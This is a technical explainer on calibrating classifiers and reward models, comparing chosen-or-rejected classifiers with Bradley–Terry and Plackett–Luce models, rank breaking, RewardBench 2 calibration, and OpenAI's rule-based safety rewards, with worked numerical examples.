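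Smooth maps did better than stepped ones throughout. The best method for several classes was structured matrix scaling, which keeps its many parameters close to their starting values when held-out data are scarce. On image tasks smaller than ImageNet, it beat nearly 95% of its competitors in an average experiment. The best one-versus-rest method used splines, which are smooth, flexible curves. Berta and colleagues did not test NA-FIR or SCIR because they found no public code for them, so we don't know how either compares with structured matrix scaling.

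Which of the two leading approaches did better depended on the number of classes. One-versus-rest splines won slightly more often than structured matrix scaling on the datasets with three classes, but fell behind as datasets with four, five and six classes were added. A comparison between two answers that allows ties has three possible verdicts, so one-versus-rest calibration with a smooth map is a reasonable choice there, judging only by the number of classes.

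## A reward model trained on "chosen" and "rejected" labels

One-versus-rest calibration splits the classification of one photograph into several yes/no questions. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) similarly split a comparison between two answers by asking of each whether the rater chose it. If a rater prefers A to B, A becomes a training example labelled "chosen" and B becomes one labelled "rejected". The classifier sees the prompt and a single answer, but not the answer it was compared with.

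The model outputs a probability q that the rater chose the answer. The reward is the logit of q, s = log(q / (1 − q)), which is 0 for q = 0.5 and about 1.1 for q = 0.75. Any off-the-shelf classifier will work, including decision trees, whereas a Bradley–Terry reward model needs a network that scores both answers and learns from the difference.

### The loss and the union bound

With log loss, the two methods penalise a comparison as follows, where σ is the S-shaped function from Platt scaling:

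Classifier: −log σ(s(chosen)) − log(1 − σ(s(rejected)))

Bradley–Terry: −log σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected))

Suppose the chosen answer scores 1 and the rejected one scores 0. The Bradley–Terry loss is 0.31 and the classifier's is 1.01. If the scores are 11 and 10, the Bradley–Terry loss is still 0.31, but the classifier's is 10. The classifier's loss is computed on each answer separately, so a low loss requires chosen answers to score above zero and rejected answers below it.

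Sun and colleagues justify the split with a union bound. If the classifier gets both labels of a pair right, the winner scores above zero and the loser below, so the pair is in the right order. The chance of at least one mistake is no larger than the two chances of a mistake added together:

P(either label wrong) ≤ P(winner's label wrong) + P(loser's label wrong)

Error rates of 5% on each label therefore leave at most 10% of pairs in the wrong order. (The paper prints the inequality for correct predictions instead of mistakes. It is true in that form too, but guarantees nothing.)

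The bound is loose when raters are inconsistent. For example, three answers, A, B and C, might have strengths 4, 2 and 1, where strength is e^r for a Bradley–Terry score r, so A beats B with probability 4 / (4 + 2). If raters compare each pair equally often, the best possible classifier gets 34% of the labels wrong, and the bound allows 69% of pairs to be out of order. But the correct ranking disagrees with the raters in only 29% of comparisons.

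Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, proved a matching result for the losses: the classifier's loss is always larger than the pairwise one. The proof multiplies out

(1 + e^−s(chosen)) (1 + e^s(rejected)) = 1 + e^−(s(chosen) − s(rejected)) + e^−s(chosen) + e^s(rejected)

The logarithm of the left side is the classifier's loss, and the logarithm of the first two terms on the right is the Bradley–Terry loss. The last two terms are positive, so the classifier's loss is larger. Pushing the classifier's loss towards zero therefore pushes the Bradley–Terry loss towards zero too. With inconsistent raters, however, neither loss gets close to zero, and the bound does not show that the same scores minimise both.

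Jung and colleagues used the losses to train language models directly, without a separate reward model. The plain classifier loss did worse than the pairwise loss. It did much better when they moved the zero point to the midpoint between the average chosen score and the average rejected score, and it then beat the pairwise loss in two of four tests. They also warn that when labels come from different prompts, a classifier can learn to recognise the topic instead of the quality, for example if users mostly approve of a model's writing and disapprove of its code. Splitting comparisons avoids this, because every prompt supplies one chosen and one rejected answer.

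### The chance of beating a random opponent

The Bradley–Terry model estimates the probability that A beats B, while the classifier estimates the probability that A beats whichever response it was paired with in the data, which Sun and colleagues call the marginal probability of winning. These probabilities differ even with unlimited data and a perfect fit.

In the example, A beats B with probability 0.667 and C with probability 0.8. If A meets only these two, equally often, raters choose it in 73.3% of its comparisons. If it also meets answers of its own strength a third of the time, the figure is 65.6%, because it wins half of those. The same calculation for the others gives:

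| | Strength | Chance of winning, other two only | Chance of winning, own strength included |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.733 | 0.656 |
| B | 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| C | 1 | 0.267 | 0.344 |

A developer who treats the logits as Bradley–Terry scores applies σ to the difference between two of them. In the first case, A's logit is 1.01 and B's is 0, so the implied chance that A beats B is σ(1.01), or 0.733.

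| | True probability | Implied, other two only | Implied, own strength included |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.667 | 0.733 | 0.656 |
| B beats C | 0.667 | 0.733 | 0.656 |
| A beats C | 0.800 | 0.883 | 0.784 |

In both cases, raters choose each answer exactly as often as the classifier predicts, so it is perfectly calibrated for the question it was built to answer. The errors appear when someone uses its output to answer a different question. Normalising the output does not help either, since dividing A's 0.733 by the sum of 0.733 and 0.5 gives 0.595.

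The pool of opponents determines whether the logits exaggerate or understate the differences in strength between answers. When each of the three answers is compared only with the other two, A's opponents have an average strength of 1.5 and C's have an average of 3. A's weaker opponents raise its score and C's stronger opponents lower its score, so the gaps between the logits are too wide.

When every answer faces the same pool, the gaps are too narrow. Let q be an answer's average chance of winning, and V the variance of that chance from one opponent to another. Raising the answer's true score by a small amount raises its logit by that amount times

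1 − V / (q(1 − q))

This factor is at most one, and it equals one only when V is zero, meaning all opponents are equally strong. A mixed pool can shrink the gaps a great deal. For example, if half the opponents have strength 1 and half have strength 100, the implied chance that A beats B falls to 0.58.

Sun and colleagues link the two kinds of score with an inequality:

s(i) ≥ r(i) − C

Here s(i) is the classifier's ideal logit for answer i, r(i) is the answer's Bradley–Terry score, and C is the logarithm of its opponents' average strength. The inequality follows from Jensen's inequality, because an answer's average chance of winning against a mixed pool is at least its chance against one opponent of average strength. C is the same for every answer only if all answers face the same pool. When each answer in the example meets only the other two, the constant is log 1.5 for answer A, log 2.5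 for answer B and log 3 for answer C.

The inequality alone does not prove that the logits rank answers correctly, since a weak answer's logit could lie far above its lower limit. *ThoughtProbe* (2025), which uses classifier logits to guide a language model's search for solutions, restates the result as an equivalence and concludes that the logits preserve the preference order. This conclusion holds when all answers face the same pool of opponents, because a stronger answer then has a better chance against every opponent. It can fail when the pools differ. Suppose A has strength 4 and meets only answers of strength 4, while B has strength 2 and meets only answers of strength 1. Raters choose A half the time and B two thirds of the time, so the classifier ranks B first. The Bradley–Terry model can avoid this mistake if other comparisons connect the two groups, because it accounts for the opponent's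 strength.

Two answers share a pool when the same language model generates them at random for the same prompt, but not when they come from a service that mostly compares strong models with other strong models. The pool can also change after training. If a better language model produces answers with strengths 4, 4 and 2, A's chance against a random opponent falls from 0.656 to 0.556, although A and the raters' preferences haven't changed. The chance that A beats B is still 0.667.

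With a shared pool, the two methods rank answers in the same order even where the Bradley–Terry model misdescribes the raters. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines data affected by something the reward model cannot observe, such as who made each judgement. It proves that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs ranks answers by their average chance of beating the alternatives. The classifier estimates this same average, which is known in voting theory as the Borda count. Any difference in ranking between the methods on such data must therefore come from limited data or imperfect fitting.

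### Whether the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues accept that the classifier may give the wrong probabilities, and argue that this does not matter. A reward model's job is to identify the better answers. Any strictly increasing function of the true reward has its maximum in the same place, so the learned reward r̂ only needs to satisfy, for every two answers a and b,

(r̂(a) − r̂(b)) (r(a) − r(b)) > 0

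They call this order consistency. Calibrated probabilities are a further requirement and, in their words, "a potentially harder problem". They draw a comparison with image classifiers, which engineers use because they are accurate, even though they are overconfident. The conference version, *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025), applies the same reasoning to the Bradley–Terry model and does not require accurate probabilities from it either.

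Only raters' labels are observed, not the true order, so the paper also proves that a model that agrees with the labels will mostly agree with the true order. The conditions are demanding. To guarantee the right order in 75% of pairs, for example, the theorem can require 99.75% agreement between the model and the labels, and labels that are right about 97% of the time on practically every pair. Human preference data are much noisier than that.

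The argument holds for best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. A reward model that ranks the answers perfectly always picks the best one.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model can make reinforcement learning arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal rewards to the answers a language model is likely to produce. They built such a model by taking their experiment's ground-truth reward and narrowing the gaps between answers without changing their order. It improved a language model with 2.8 billion parameters more slowly than reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the language model's own answer pairs correctly. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the rewards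 and −0.28 with accuracy on those pairs. With longer training, however, the true reward levelled off sooner under the less accurate models and could fall.

Razin and colleagues put all rewards on a common scale, so the effect did not come from multiplying every reward by the same number. The classifier's logits can differ from the true scores by more than a constant multiple, because the factor 1 − V / (q(1 − q)) varies from answer to answer. Nobody has shown that this slows training in practice, but it could, even when the logits rank the answers correctly.

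Most reinforcement learning from human feedback also penalises the language model for moving away from its starting point. Under this penalty, the ideal model multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/γ), where γ is the strength of the penalty. The size of the gaps between rewards therefore determines how far each answer's probability moves. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of two answers that beat a reference answer with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999. With γ = 1 and ordinary Bradley–Terry scores, training increases the second answer's probability relative to the first by a factor of 10. If the reward is instead the logarithm of the probability of beating the reference, the factor is 1.01. Both rewards rank the answers identically, so a developer cannot use the ranking to decide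 which result is better.

Adding rewards together also depends on the gaps between them. Wang and colleagues suppose that one answer beats the reference with probability 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.9 on harmlessness, while another does so with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. The sums of their Bradley–Terry scores are equal, so the second answer's harmlessness makes up for its unhelpfulness. Adding the logarithms of the probabilities instead favours the first answer. If the two judgements are independent and the probabilities are accurate, this sum is the logarithm of the chance that an answer beats the reference on both, and that chance is about 1.8 times as high for the first answer. Wang and colleagues also avoid the problem of a mixed pool by comparing every answer with the same reference, which makes the gaps between logits exact.

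Sometimes the chance of beating a random opponent is the right target. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) proved that a developer who wants a language model to win as often as possible against its starting version, with the usual penalty for moving away from it, should reward each answer by the share of the starting version's answers that it beats. They call this a calibrated reward, but it is a percentile under the reward model and isn't checked against how often people prefer one answer to another. They compute it by sampling answers from the starting version, which fixes the pool of opponents. The percentile depends only on how the reward model ranks answers, so this use supports the case for order consistency, provided that the developer does the extra sampling.

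Thresholds have no such remedy. A system that accepts the model's choice when its probability reaches 0.7 would accept A over B, because the implied probability is 0.733, although raters prefer A only 66.7% of the time. Someone who wants to keep the classifier can fit a calibration map to its logit differences on held-out pairs. In the example, multiplying the differences by 0.69 corrects all three probabilities when each answer is compared only with the other two, and multiplying by 1.08 corrects them when the pool also includes answers of the same strength. A single multiplier works here because the three strengths are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The strengths of real answers may not be evenly spaced. A new pool also requires a new map.

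### The experiments

Sun and colleagues compared the methods in more than 12,000 runs. They used two versions of Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, one with extra training on example answers and one without, which gave six base models. The prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, which have about 42,000 training prompts each.

A simulated rater, rather than people, labelled these answers. Existing reward models, called golden reward models, scored each answer, and these scores counted as the truth. The rater preferred the answer with the higher score with probability σ(β × gap), where the gap is the difference between the two scores. Raising β from 0.5 to 10 reduced the share of wrong labels from 38% to 5%. The researchers also varied the number of comparisons from 5,000 to 40,000 and ran every setting with five random seeds.

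The Bradley–Terry model was a small neural network that took numerical summaries of the prompt and answer as input. One version of the classifier used the same kind of network, and the other used decision trees. In the test, each reward model picked the best of 500 answers to each of about 2,300 new prompts. The test then compared the golden scores of these picks with those of the base model's ordinary answers.

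| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10% of labels wrong | Bradley–Terry did better |
| More labels wrong | Classifiers lost less performance |
| 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons, β = 1 | Classifiers did better throughout |

The paper concludes that classifiers generally do better. On their project page, Sun, Shen and Ton more cautiously call the classifier's performance "comparable" in most experiments. Even comparable performance would be notable, because the simulated raters followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, which gave the Bradley–Terry model an advantage. That advantage would disappear with real raters, but the shared pool that protects the classifier's ranking might disappear too.

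The researchers also compared answers to different prompts, which improved the results for both methods. This helped most when the two answers to a prompt were of similar quality, because pairing answers across prompts then tends to widen the quality gap, making a wrong label less likely. It also gives all answers in the dataset the same pool of opponents, but that pool is more varied, which tends to narrow the gaps between logits. A golden reward model can easily compare a poem with a tax explanation, but human raters may find that much harder, and the simulation does not test this.

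These results measure ranking and optimisation, and only at the top of the ranking, because the test depends on a single pick out of 500. Sun and colleagues report no ECE, Brier score or other measure of calibration for either method. They could have measured calibration directly, because the true probability for every pair in their simulation is σ(β × gap).

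## Rankings broken into pairwise judgements

A chosen-or-rejected classifier splits each comparison into two labels, and the comparison itself may come from a longer ranking. For InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI released before ChatGPT, labellers ranked several answers to each prompt. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) describes how OpenAI then split each ranking of K answers into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to them. Ranking four answers gives six pairs, and ranking nine gives 36.

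A model trained on pairs estimates the probability that one answer beats another. Someone choosing among four answers needs the probability that a given answer is the best of the four. Thies and colleagues define calibration for both probabilities and prove that a model can be calibrated for one without being calibrated for the other.

### The Plackett–Luce model

The Plackett–Luce model describes a ranking as a series of choices. The rater picks the best answer, then the best of those left, and so on. Each answer has a score r, and the probability that answer i is the best of K answers is

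P(i is best) = e^r(i) / (e^r(1) + … + e^r(K))

The probability of a whole ranking is the product of the probabilities of choosing each answer in turn from those that remain. If answers A, B and C have strengths (e^r) of 4, 2 and 1, A is ranked first with probability 4/7, or 0.571, and B then beats C with probability 2/3, so the ranking A-B-C has probability 0.381. With two answers, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model.

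The chance of being best is a one-versus-rest probability, because the outcome is either that A is best or that any other answer is. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by e^r(i) gives

P(i is best) = σ(r(i) − log of the other answers' total strength)

A therefore has the same chance of winning as if it faced a single opponent of strength 3. The K probabilities sum to one without normalisation. They differ from the output of the chosen-or-rejected classifier, which was 0.733 for A, the chance that A beats an opponent drawn at random from the other two.

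The pairwise judgements in one ranking are not independent, so multiplying A's two pairwise probabilities does not give its chance of being best. A beats B with probability 0.667 and C with probability 0.8. The product is 0.533, but A's chance of being best is 0.571. In the model, a rater's impression of each answer is its score plus random noise. If A came out above B, the noise probably favoured A, which raises its chance of beating C from 0.8 to 0.857.

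### When rank breaking works

Rank breaking turns a ranking into pairs and fits a model as if each pair were a separate judgement. The method is *consistent* if the fitted scores approach the true ones as the number of rankings grows. It can be consistent even though it ignores the dependence between pairs, but some choices of pairs make it inconsistent.

Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, give the condition under Plackett–Luce. Among the comparisons of A and B that the method keeps, the ratio of A's wins to B's must equal the ratio of their strengths. Using every pair in a full ranking satisfies this condition, as does comparing only the winner with each loser. Comparing only neighbours in the ranking satisfies it only if all answers are equally strong.

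The table shows what happens to strengths of 4, 2 and 1 with unlimited rankings.

| Pairs kept from each ranking | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.800 |
| Winner against each loser | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.800 |
| Neighbours only | 0.633 | 0.648 | 0.733 |
| Worst answer against each of the others | 0.732 | 0.681 | 0.853 |

The first two rows match the true probabilities. Keeping only neighbouring pairs understates the differences because B lies between A and C more often when A beats C than when it loses. This discards 48% of A's wins over C, but only 24% of A's losses to C.

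The last row shows the result of asking raters only to name the worst answer, which gives a partial ordering because the order of the other two is unknown. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these pairs gives A a strength of 5.8 relative to C instead of 4, and more data would not fix this error. Asking raters for the best answer gives the same number of pairs and the right scores.

Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, explain how to choose pairs from a partial ordering. The usual practice is to extract every pair whose order is known and weight them all equally, which is inconsistent in general. In the consistent method, each item whose position relative to all the others is known, and which has at least one item below it, is compared with everything below it, at equal weight. In their example with six items, the partial ordering settles 13 pairs.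 Only two items qualify, the first with five items below it and the fifth with one, so the consistent method uses six of the 13 pairs.

If a rater names the two best of four answers without ordering them, four pairs have a known order, but no answer has a known position relative to all the others. The developer can add up the Plackett–Luce probabilities of all the full rankings that fit the rater's answer. Only four rankings fit in this example, but long lists can have too many for this to be practical.

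Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, proved that for full rankings this pattern is necessary as well as sufficient. Each position must be compared with all lower positions at equal weight, though different positions can have different weights. Their result covers fitting by log loss, which reward models use, but it depends on Plackett–Luce's noise assumption. If the noise follows a bell curve instead, only equal weighting of all pairs is consistent, and the fit must use the pairwise formula for that noise rather than Bradley–Terry's.

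Consistent methods can still differ in how much data they need. Zhu and colleagues proved that under Plackett–Luce, fitting whole rankings gives less variable estimates than splitting them into all pairs. Negahban, Oh and colleagues (2017), in *Learning from Comparisons and Choices*, also found that fitting whole rankings was more accurate in simulations. The two methods did about equally well on real data from 7,200 people who had each rated 100 jokes.

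### When people do not follow the model

All these guarantees assume that people choose as Plackett–Luce describes. This is doubtful partly because the model adds separate noise to each answer, even when two answers are nearly identical. Suppose A has strength 4 and B has strength 2, so A wins two thirds of the time. Adding an exact copy of B lowers A's chance of being best to 4/8, or one half. A rater who notices the copy would presumably still pick A two thirds of the time. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) raises the same problem, calling it improbable that one person would judge several copies of the same two items independently. Language models often give similar answers to the same prompt, so the problem could be common.

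Azari Soufiani and colleagues also tested their method on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, which Plackett–Luce fits poorly. In simulated data, using all pairs was about as accurate as fitting whole rankings. On the sushi data, its scores were further from those that the whole-ranking method gave for the full dataset. When the model is wrong, methods that should agree can give different scores.

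### Right about every pair, wrong about the best

Thies and colleagues distinguish several kinds of calibration for a model that gives a probability to every possible ranking:

| Kind | What the forecast must get right |
|---|---|
| Full-rank | The probabilities of all rankings together |
| Sub-k | The order of any k chosen items (pairs, if k = 2) |
| Top-k | Which k items come first, and in what order (the best item, if k = 1) |

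Each kind of calibration also has a weaker version that checks one probability at a time, as class-wise calibration does. Full-rank calibration implies the other two, but calibration on pairs does not imply calibration on the best item.

The counterexample has three items, and all six rankings are equally likely. The model gives probability 1/3 to each of 1-2-3 and 3-2-1, and 1/12 to each of the other four.

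| Event | True probability | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 beats 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 beats 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 beats 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 is best | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| 2 is best | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 3 is best | 1/3 | 5/12 |

The two rankings to which the model assigns the highest probability are opposites, so their effects on each pairwise probability cancel. Both put item 2 in the middle, so the model gives item 2 half its true chance of being best, an error that a test on pairs would not detect.

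The reverse can also happen. If the model instead gives probability 1/3 to each of the rankings 1-2-3, 2-1-3 and 3-1-2, every item has the correct chance of being best, but item 1 has a 2/3 chance of beating item 2.

Checking the six rankings one at a time does not rule out such errors either. In another of their examples, with two equally common prompts, a model passes that test even though it puts item 1's chance of being best at 1/2 for one prompt and 1/6 for the other, when the true chance is 1/3 for both. It gives the ranking 1-3-2, for example, a probability of 1/6 on both prompts. That ranking never occurs on one prompt and occurs a third of the time on the other, which averages 1/6 across the two.

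A Plackett–Luce model could not produce the forecasts in the table. If every pair is at 1/2, all the strengths are equal and each item is best with probability 1/3. But people's choices could follow that pattern. Suppose items 1, 2 and 3 are a short, a medium and a long answer, and that most raters want either the shortest or the longest. A third of them rank the answers 1-2-3, a third rank them 3-2-1, and the rest are spread evenly over the other four rankings. With unlimited data, three methods that are all consistent under Plackett–Luce give these results:

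| | Medium answer is best | Medium beats short |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 0.167 | 0.500 |
| Model fitted to all pairs | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| Model fitted to winner against each loser | 0.167 | 0.286 |
| Model fitted to whole rankings | 0.377 | 0.548 |

The model fitted to all pairs is perfectly calibrated on pairs, but it gives the medium answer twice its true chance of being best. A calibration map fitted to pairs would not change this estimate, because there is no error on pairs to correct. Fitting only the pairs that match the winner with each loser gives the correct chance of being best but the wrong pairwise probabilities. Fitting whole rankings is the most efficient method when raters follow Plackett–Luce, but in this example it gets both wrong. A developer who suspects that raters do not follow Plackett–Luce should choose which pairs to fit based on the probability the system will use,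 and test that probability directly.

### Political parties and films

Thies and colleagues looked for such errors in two sets of human rankings. The political data contain 170 rankings of six German parties, which the models had to predict from survey answers, such as how conservative the respondent considered a party. The film data contain 602 rankings of 15 films, based on star ratings. The researchers compared five models:

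- a Plackett–Luce model trained on whole rankings
- a Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely the further it is from one central ranking
- a classifier that treats each ranking as a class
- a pairwise learner, with a separate yes/no classifier for each pair of items
- a Plackett–Luce model fitted to the pairwise learner's probabilities.

The pairwise learner had the best calibration on pairs. It uses 15 classifiers for the parties and 105 for the films, and applies Platt scaling to the output of each. The researchers describe no such step for the Plackett–Luce and Mallows models, so the comparison somewhat favours the pairwise learner.

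The pairwise learner gives no probabilities for whole rankings. To get them, the researchers treated its outputs as Bradley–Terry probabilities and fitted scores to them. The resulting Plackett–Luce model was poorly calibrated.

Part of the reason is probably that a single set of scores cannot reproduce every combination of pairwise probabilities. Six parties have 15 pairs but only five independent score differences. Suppose the pairwise learner correctly estimates that A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and A and C are even. To match the first two figures, a Bradley–Terry model would have to predict that A beats C 69% of the time. The best fit gives 53%, 53% and 57% for the three pairs, so all three probabilities are now wrong.

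Thies and colleagues attribute the poor result to rank breaking. Rank breaking cannot be the whole explanation, because the Plackett–Luce model trained on unbroken rankings was also poorly calibrated. Plackett–Luce may not describe these people's preferences well, and 170 rankings are not many to learn from. The Mallows model did badly too. The classifier that treated rankings as classes was well calibrated in some tests but badly calibrated on pairs in both datasets.

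The researchers also tested the models on datasets made from ordinary classification tasks, where a simple classifier's class probabilities determined the rankings. Again, the pairwise learner was the best calibrated most often, and the Plackett–Luce model built from it again did worse.

The ECE is misleading for longer rankings, as it is when there are many classes, because the number of possible rankings is so large. Fifteen films can be ranked in about 1.3 trillion ways. Almost all the models had a high ECE when ranking two or three items and a low one when ranking more than four. Counting only the most common rankings, which together make up 95% of those observed, did not solve the problem. Thies and colleagues recommend testing pairs first. If the ECE for pairs is above about 0.1, the model cannot be calibrated on longer rankings, however low the ECE for those rankings is.

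### Reward models on RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 gives each reward model a prompt and four answers, one of which is correct. Thies and colleagues tested the Bradley–Terry models on its leaderboard in five categories: factuality, mathematics, safety, following precise instructions, and focus, which tests whether a model can detect answers that don't address the question. They left out a sixth category, ties, because its prompts can have several correct answers. They also left out two models trained with a different method, whose scores don't fit the Plackett–Luce formula.

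The test uses a softmax to turn each model's scores for four answers into each answer's probability of being the best. For example, scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 become 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. (The paper's appendix omits the exponentials from the formula, but reward scores can be negative, so that version would not always give probabilities.) The researchers then compute a single ECE over the probabilities for all prompts and answers, using ten equal-width bins, and call it the top-1 ECE.

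The ECE here covers all four answers, not just the model's top answer, which makes it smaller. Suppose a model always gives its top answer a probability of 0.99 and is right 80% of the time. The probabilities for the top answers are too high by 0.19, but they make up only a quarter of the predictions. Those for the other answers are too low by about 0.06. The ECE is therefore 0.095, half of what it would be for the top answers alone.

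The researchers ranked the models by ECE and by benchmark score and compared the two orders. Calibration and accuracy were strongly but imperfectly correlated. The correlation was strongest for the overall score. Among the categories, it was strongest for focus and safety and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions, where one slip can ruin an answer. The researchers suggest that an answer can be more or less focused or safe, so a reward model's confidence can follow the answer's quality. They did not test this explanation.

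Some of the correlation may be arithmetic. If every model gave its top-scoring answer a probability of 0.99, a model with 70% accuracy would have an ECE of 0.145 and one with 90% accuracy would have 0.045. Ranking the models by accuracy or by ECE would then give the same order, even though no model's confidence distinguished easy prompts from hard ones. The researchers used each model's scores without a temperature or other calibration map. Fitting one on held-out prompts would show how much of the error comes only from the scale of the scores. On RM-Bench, another benchmark with fixed right answers, *WildReward* reports an ECE of 2.76% after Platt scaling, but for choices between two answers, so the figure isn't directly comparable.

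RewardBench 2 specifies in advance which answer is correct, so it measures how well a model's probabilities predict correctness. A reward model trained on human preferences instead estimates the probability that a rater will prefer an answer. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a correct proof to a wrong one that is better written. A model that gives the correct proof a probability of 0.6 is calibrated to those raters, but it looks underconfident on the benchmark, which counts the correct proof as the winner every time. A model that gives the correct proof 0.99 does almost perfectly on the benchmark but overestimates the share of raters who prefer that proof by 39 percentage points.

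## OpenAI's rule-based rewards: combining yes/no criteria

Comparisons and rankings record which reply people prefer, but not why. A developer with a written policy can ask a language model yes/no questions about one reply at a time, such as whether it contains a short apology, and calculate a reward from the answers. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, which OpenAI used to teach its models when and how to refuse unsafe requests. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company had used the method since the launch of GPT-4. OpenAI replaced it with a different reward for GPT-5 in 2025.

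OpenAI developed rule-based rewards partly because human raters fill gaps in their instructions with their own ideas. When ranking replies about self-harm, some raters favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users elsewhere. Human labels also go out of date when the policy changes.

### From criteria to a reward

1. The policy assigns each request a response type. A *hard refusal* is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A *soft refusal*, for messages about self-harm, is more empathetic. For safe requests, the model should *comply*.
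2. A language model, the grader, reads the request, the reply and one criterion, and answers "yes" or "no". The system records the probabilities of these two words, so a criterion can get 0.9 instead of a plain yes. There are 21 criteria.
3. The system turns the criteria into probabilities for five classes, which here are grades for a single reply: ideal, acceptable but with flaws of style, unacceptable, illogical, and containing disallowed content.
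4. The probabilities of the criteria and classes become features φ, between 18 and 23 of them depending on the response type. A linear model gives each feature a weight w and adds the result to the score of an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness:

R(total) = R(helpful) + Σ w(i) φ(i)

To fit the weights, the researchers had a language model write four replies to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, these might be a perfect refusal, two refusals with flaws such as a judgemental tone, and one reply with disallowed content. The policy determines their order, so nobody has to compare them by hand. The fit minimises the hinge loss

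max(0, 1 + R(total) of the worse reply − R(total) of the better reply)

This loss is zero once the better reply scores at least one point higher. Unlike log loss, it does not push the gap towards the observed win rate, so the total reward can't be read as a Bradley–Terry score. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per response type would have been enough.

The only human labels for the criteria were on 518 replies, which the researchers marked themselves and used to tune the grader's prompts.

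### Multiplying the probabilities

To get the class probabilities in step 3, the system multiplies the probabilities of the criteria that define each class, then normalises across the classes. Multiplication gives the right answer only if the criteria are independent.

A simplified scheme from the paper sorts replies into three classes for cases where the model should give a hard refusal. An ideal reply refuses without complying and is not judgemental. A less good reply also refuses without complying but is judgemental, and an unacceptable reply complies.

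Suppose the grader gives 0.9 to each of "refuses", "is not judgemental" and "does not comply", and that all three probabilities are calibrated. Of 100 replies with these scores, 10 fail to refuse, 10 are judgemental and 10 comply. The number of ideal replies can range from 70, if no reply has more than one flaw, to 90, if the same 10 replies have all three. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.729, or about 73 ideal replies in 100.

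| Class | Product | After normalisation | Truth if flaws always coincide | Truth if flaws never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.729 | 0.801 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Less good | 0.081 | 0.089 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Unacceptable | 0.100 | 0.110 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| None of these | not computed | not computed | 0 | 0.1 |

The last row is for replies that neither refuse nor comply, for instance because they change the subject.

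The product for "unacceptable" is correct in both cases because the class has only one criterion, but normalisation makes it too high. The three products sum to 0.91, so dividing by that sum raises each of them by about 10%. When the flaws always coincide, the missing probability should all go to "ideal", but normalisation also raises "less good", whose true probability is zero.

The products can be wrong even when they sum to one. In the same simplified scheme, an ideal reply to a safe request must meet two criteria: it answers at least part of the request, and it answers all of it. Suppose their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8. Every full answer also meets the first criterion, so the chance of meeting both is 0.8, but the product is 0.72. The "less good" class, for replies that answer only part of the request, gets 0.18 instead of 0.1. "Unacceptable" gets 0.1, so the total is one and normalisation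 doesn't correct the errors. The full system avoids this overlap by leaving partial compliance out of the classes for safe requests and using it only as a separate feature.

The problem grows with the number of criteria. In the full system, an ideal hard refusal has to satisfy 14 criteria. If each has a probability of 0.95, the product is 0.49, but the true probability that all 14 are satisfied could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.95. The class for disallowed content has only one criterion, so its product doesn't shrink. If these were the only two classes and disallowed content had a probability of 0.05, normalisation would turn 0.49 and 0.05 into 0.91 and 0.09, nearly doubling the probability assigned to disallowed content.

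There is evidence that criteria depend on one another. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a reply met one criterion from its verdicts on the others. Given one reply that met the criterion and one that didn't, the prediction was higher for the one that met it 65.8% of the time, averaged over four datasets, compared with the 50% expected if the verdicts were independent. A single language model gave all the verdicts, so part of the effect may come from that model judging some replies generously on every criterion.

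Yazdani and colleagues assume that criteria are independent only among replies of equal quality. Suppose four in five replies are careful and meet each of three criteria 99% of the time, while the rest meet each 54% of the time. Overall, 90% of replies meet each criterion and 81% meet all three, whereas multiplying the three overall rates would give 72.9%. This approach accounts for correlation caused by the quality of the reply, but not for criteria linked by their meaning, such as refusing and complying.

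### What the fitted weights can repair

Inaccurate class probabilities can still produce a useful reward, because the fitted weights can correct some errors. If the grader's probabilities for "judgemental" only range from 0.4 to 0.6 when they should range from 0 to 1, a weight five times as large restores their effect on the reward. If the probabilities are too high by the same amount for every reply, the error cancels when the system compares two replies to the same prompt. A larger weight can also compensate if every product for "ideal" is too small by the same factor.

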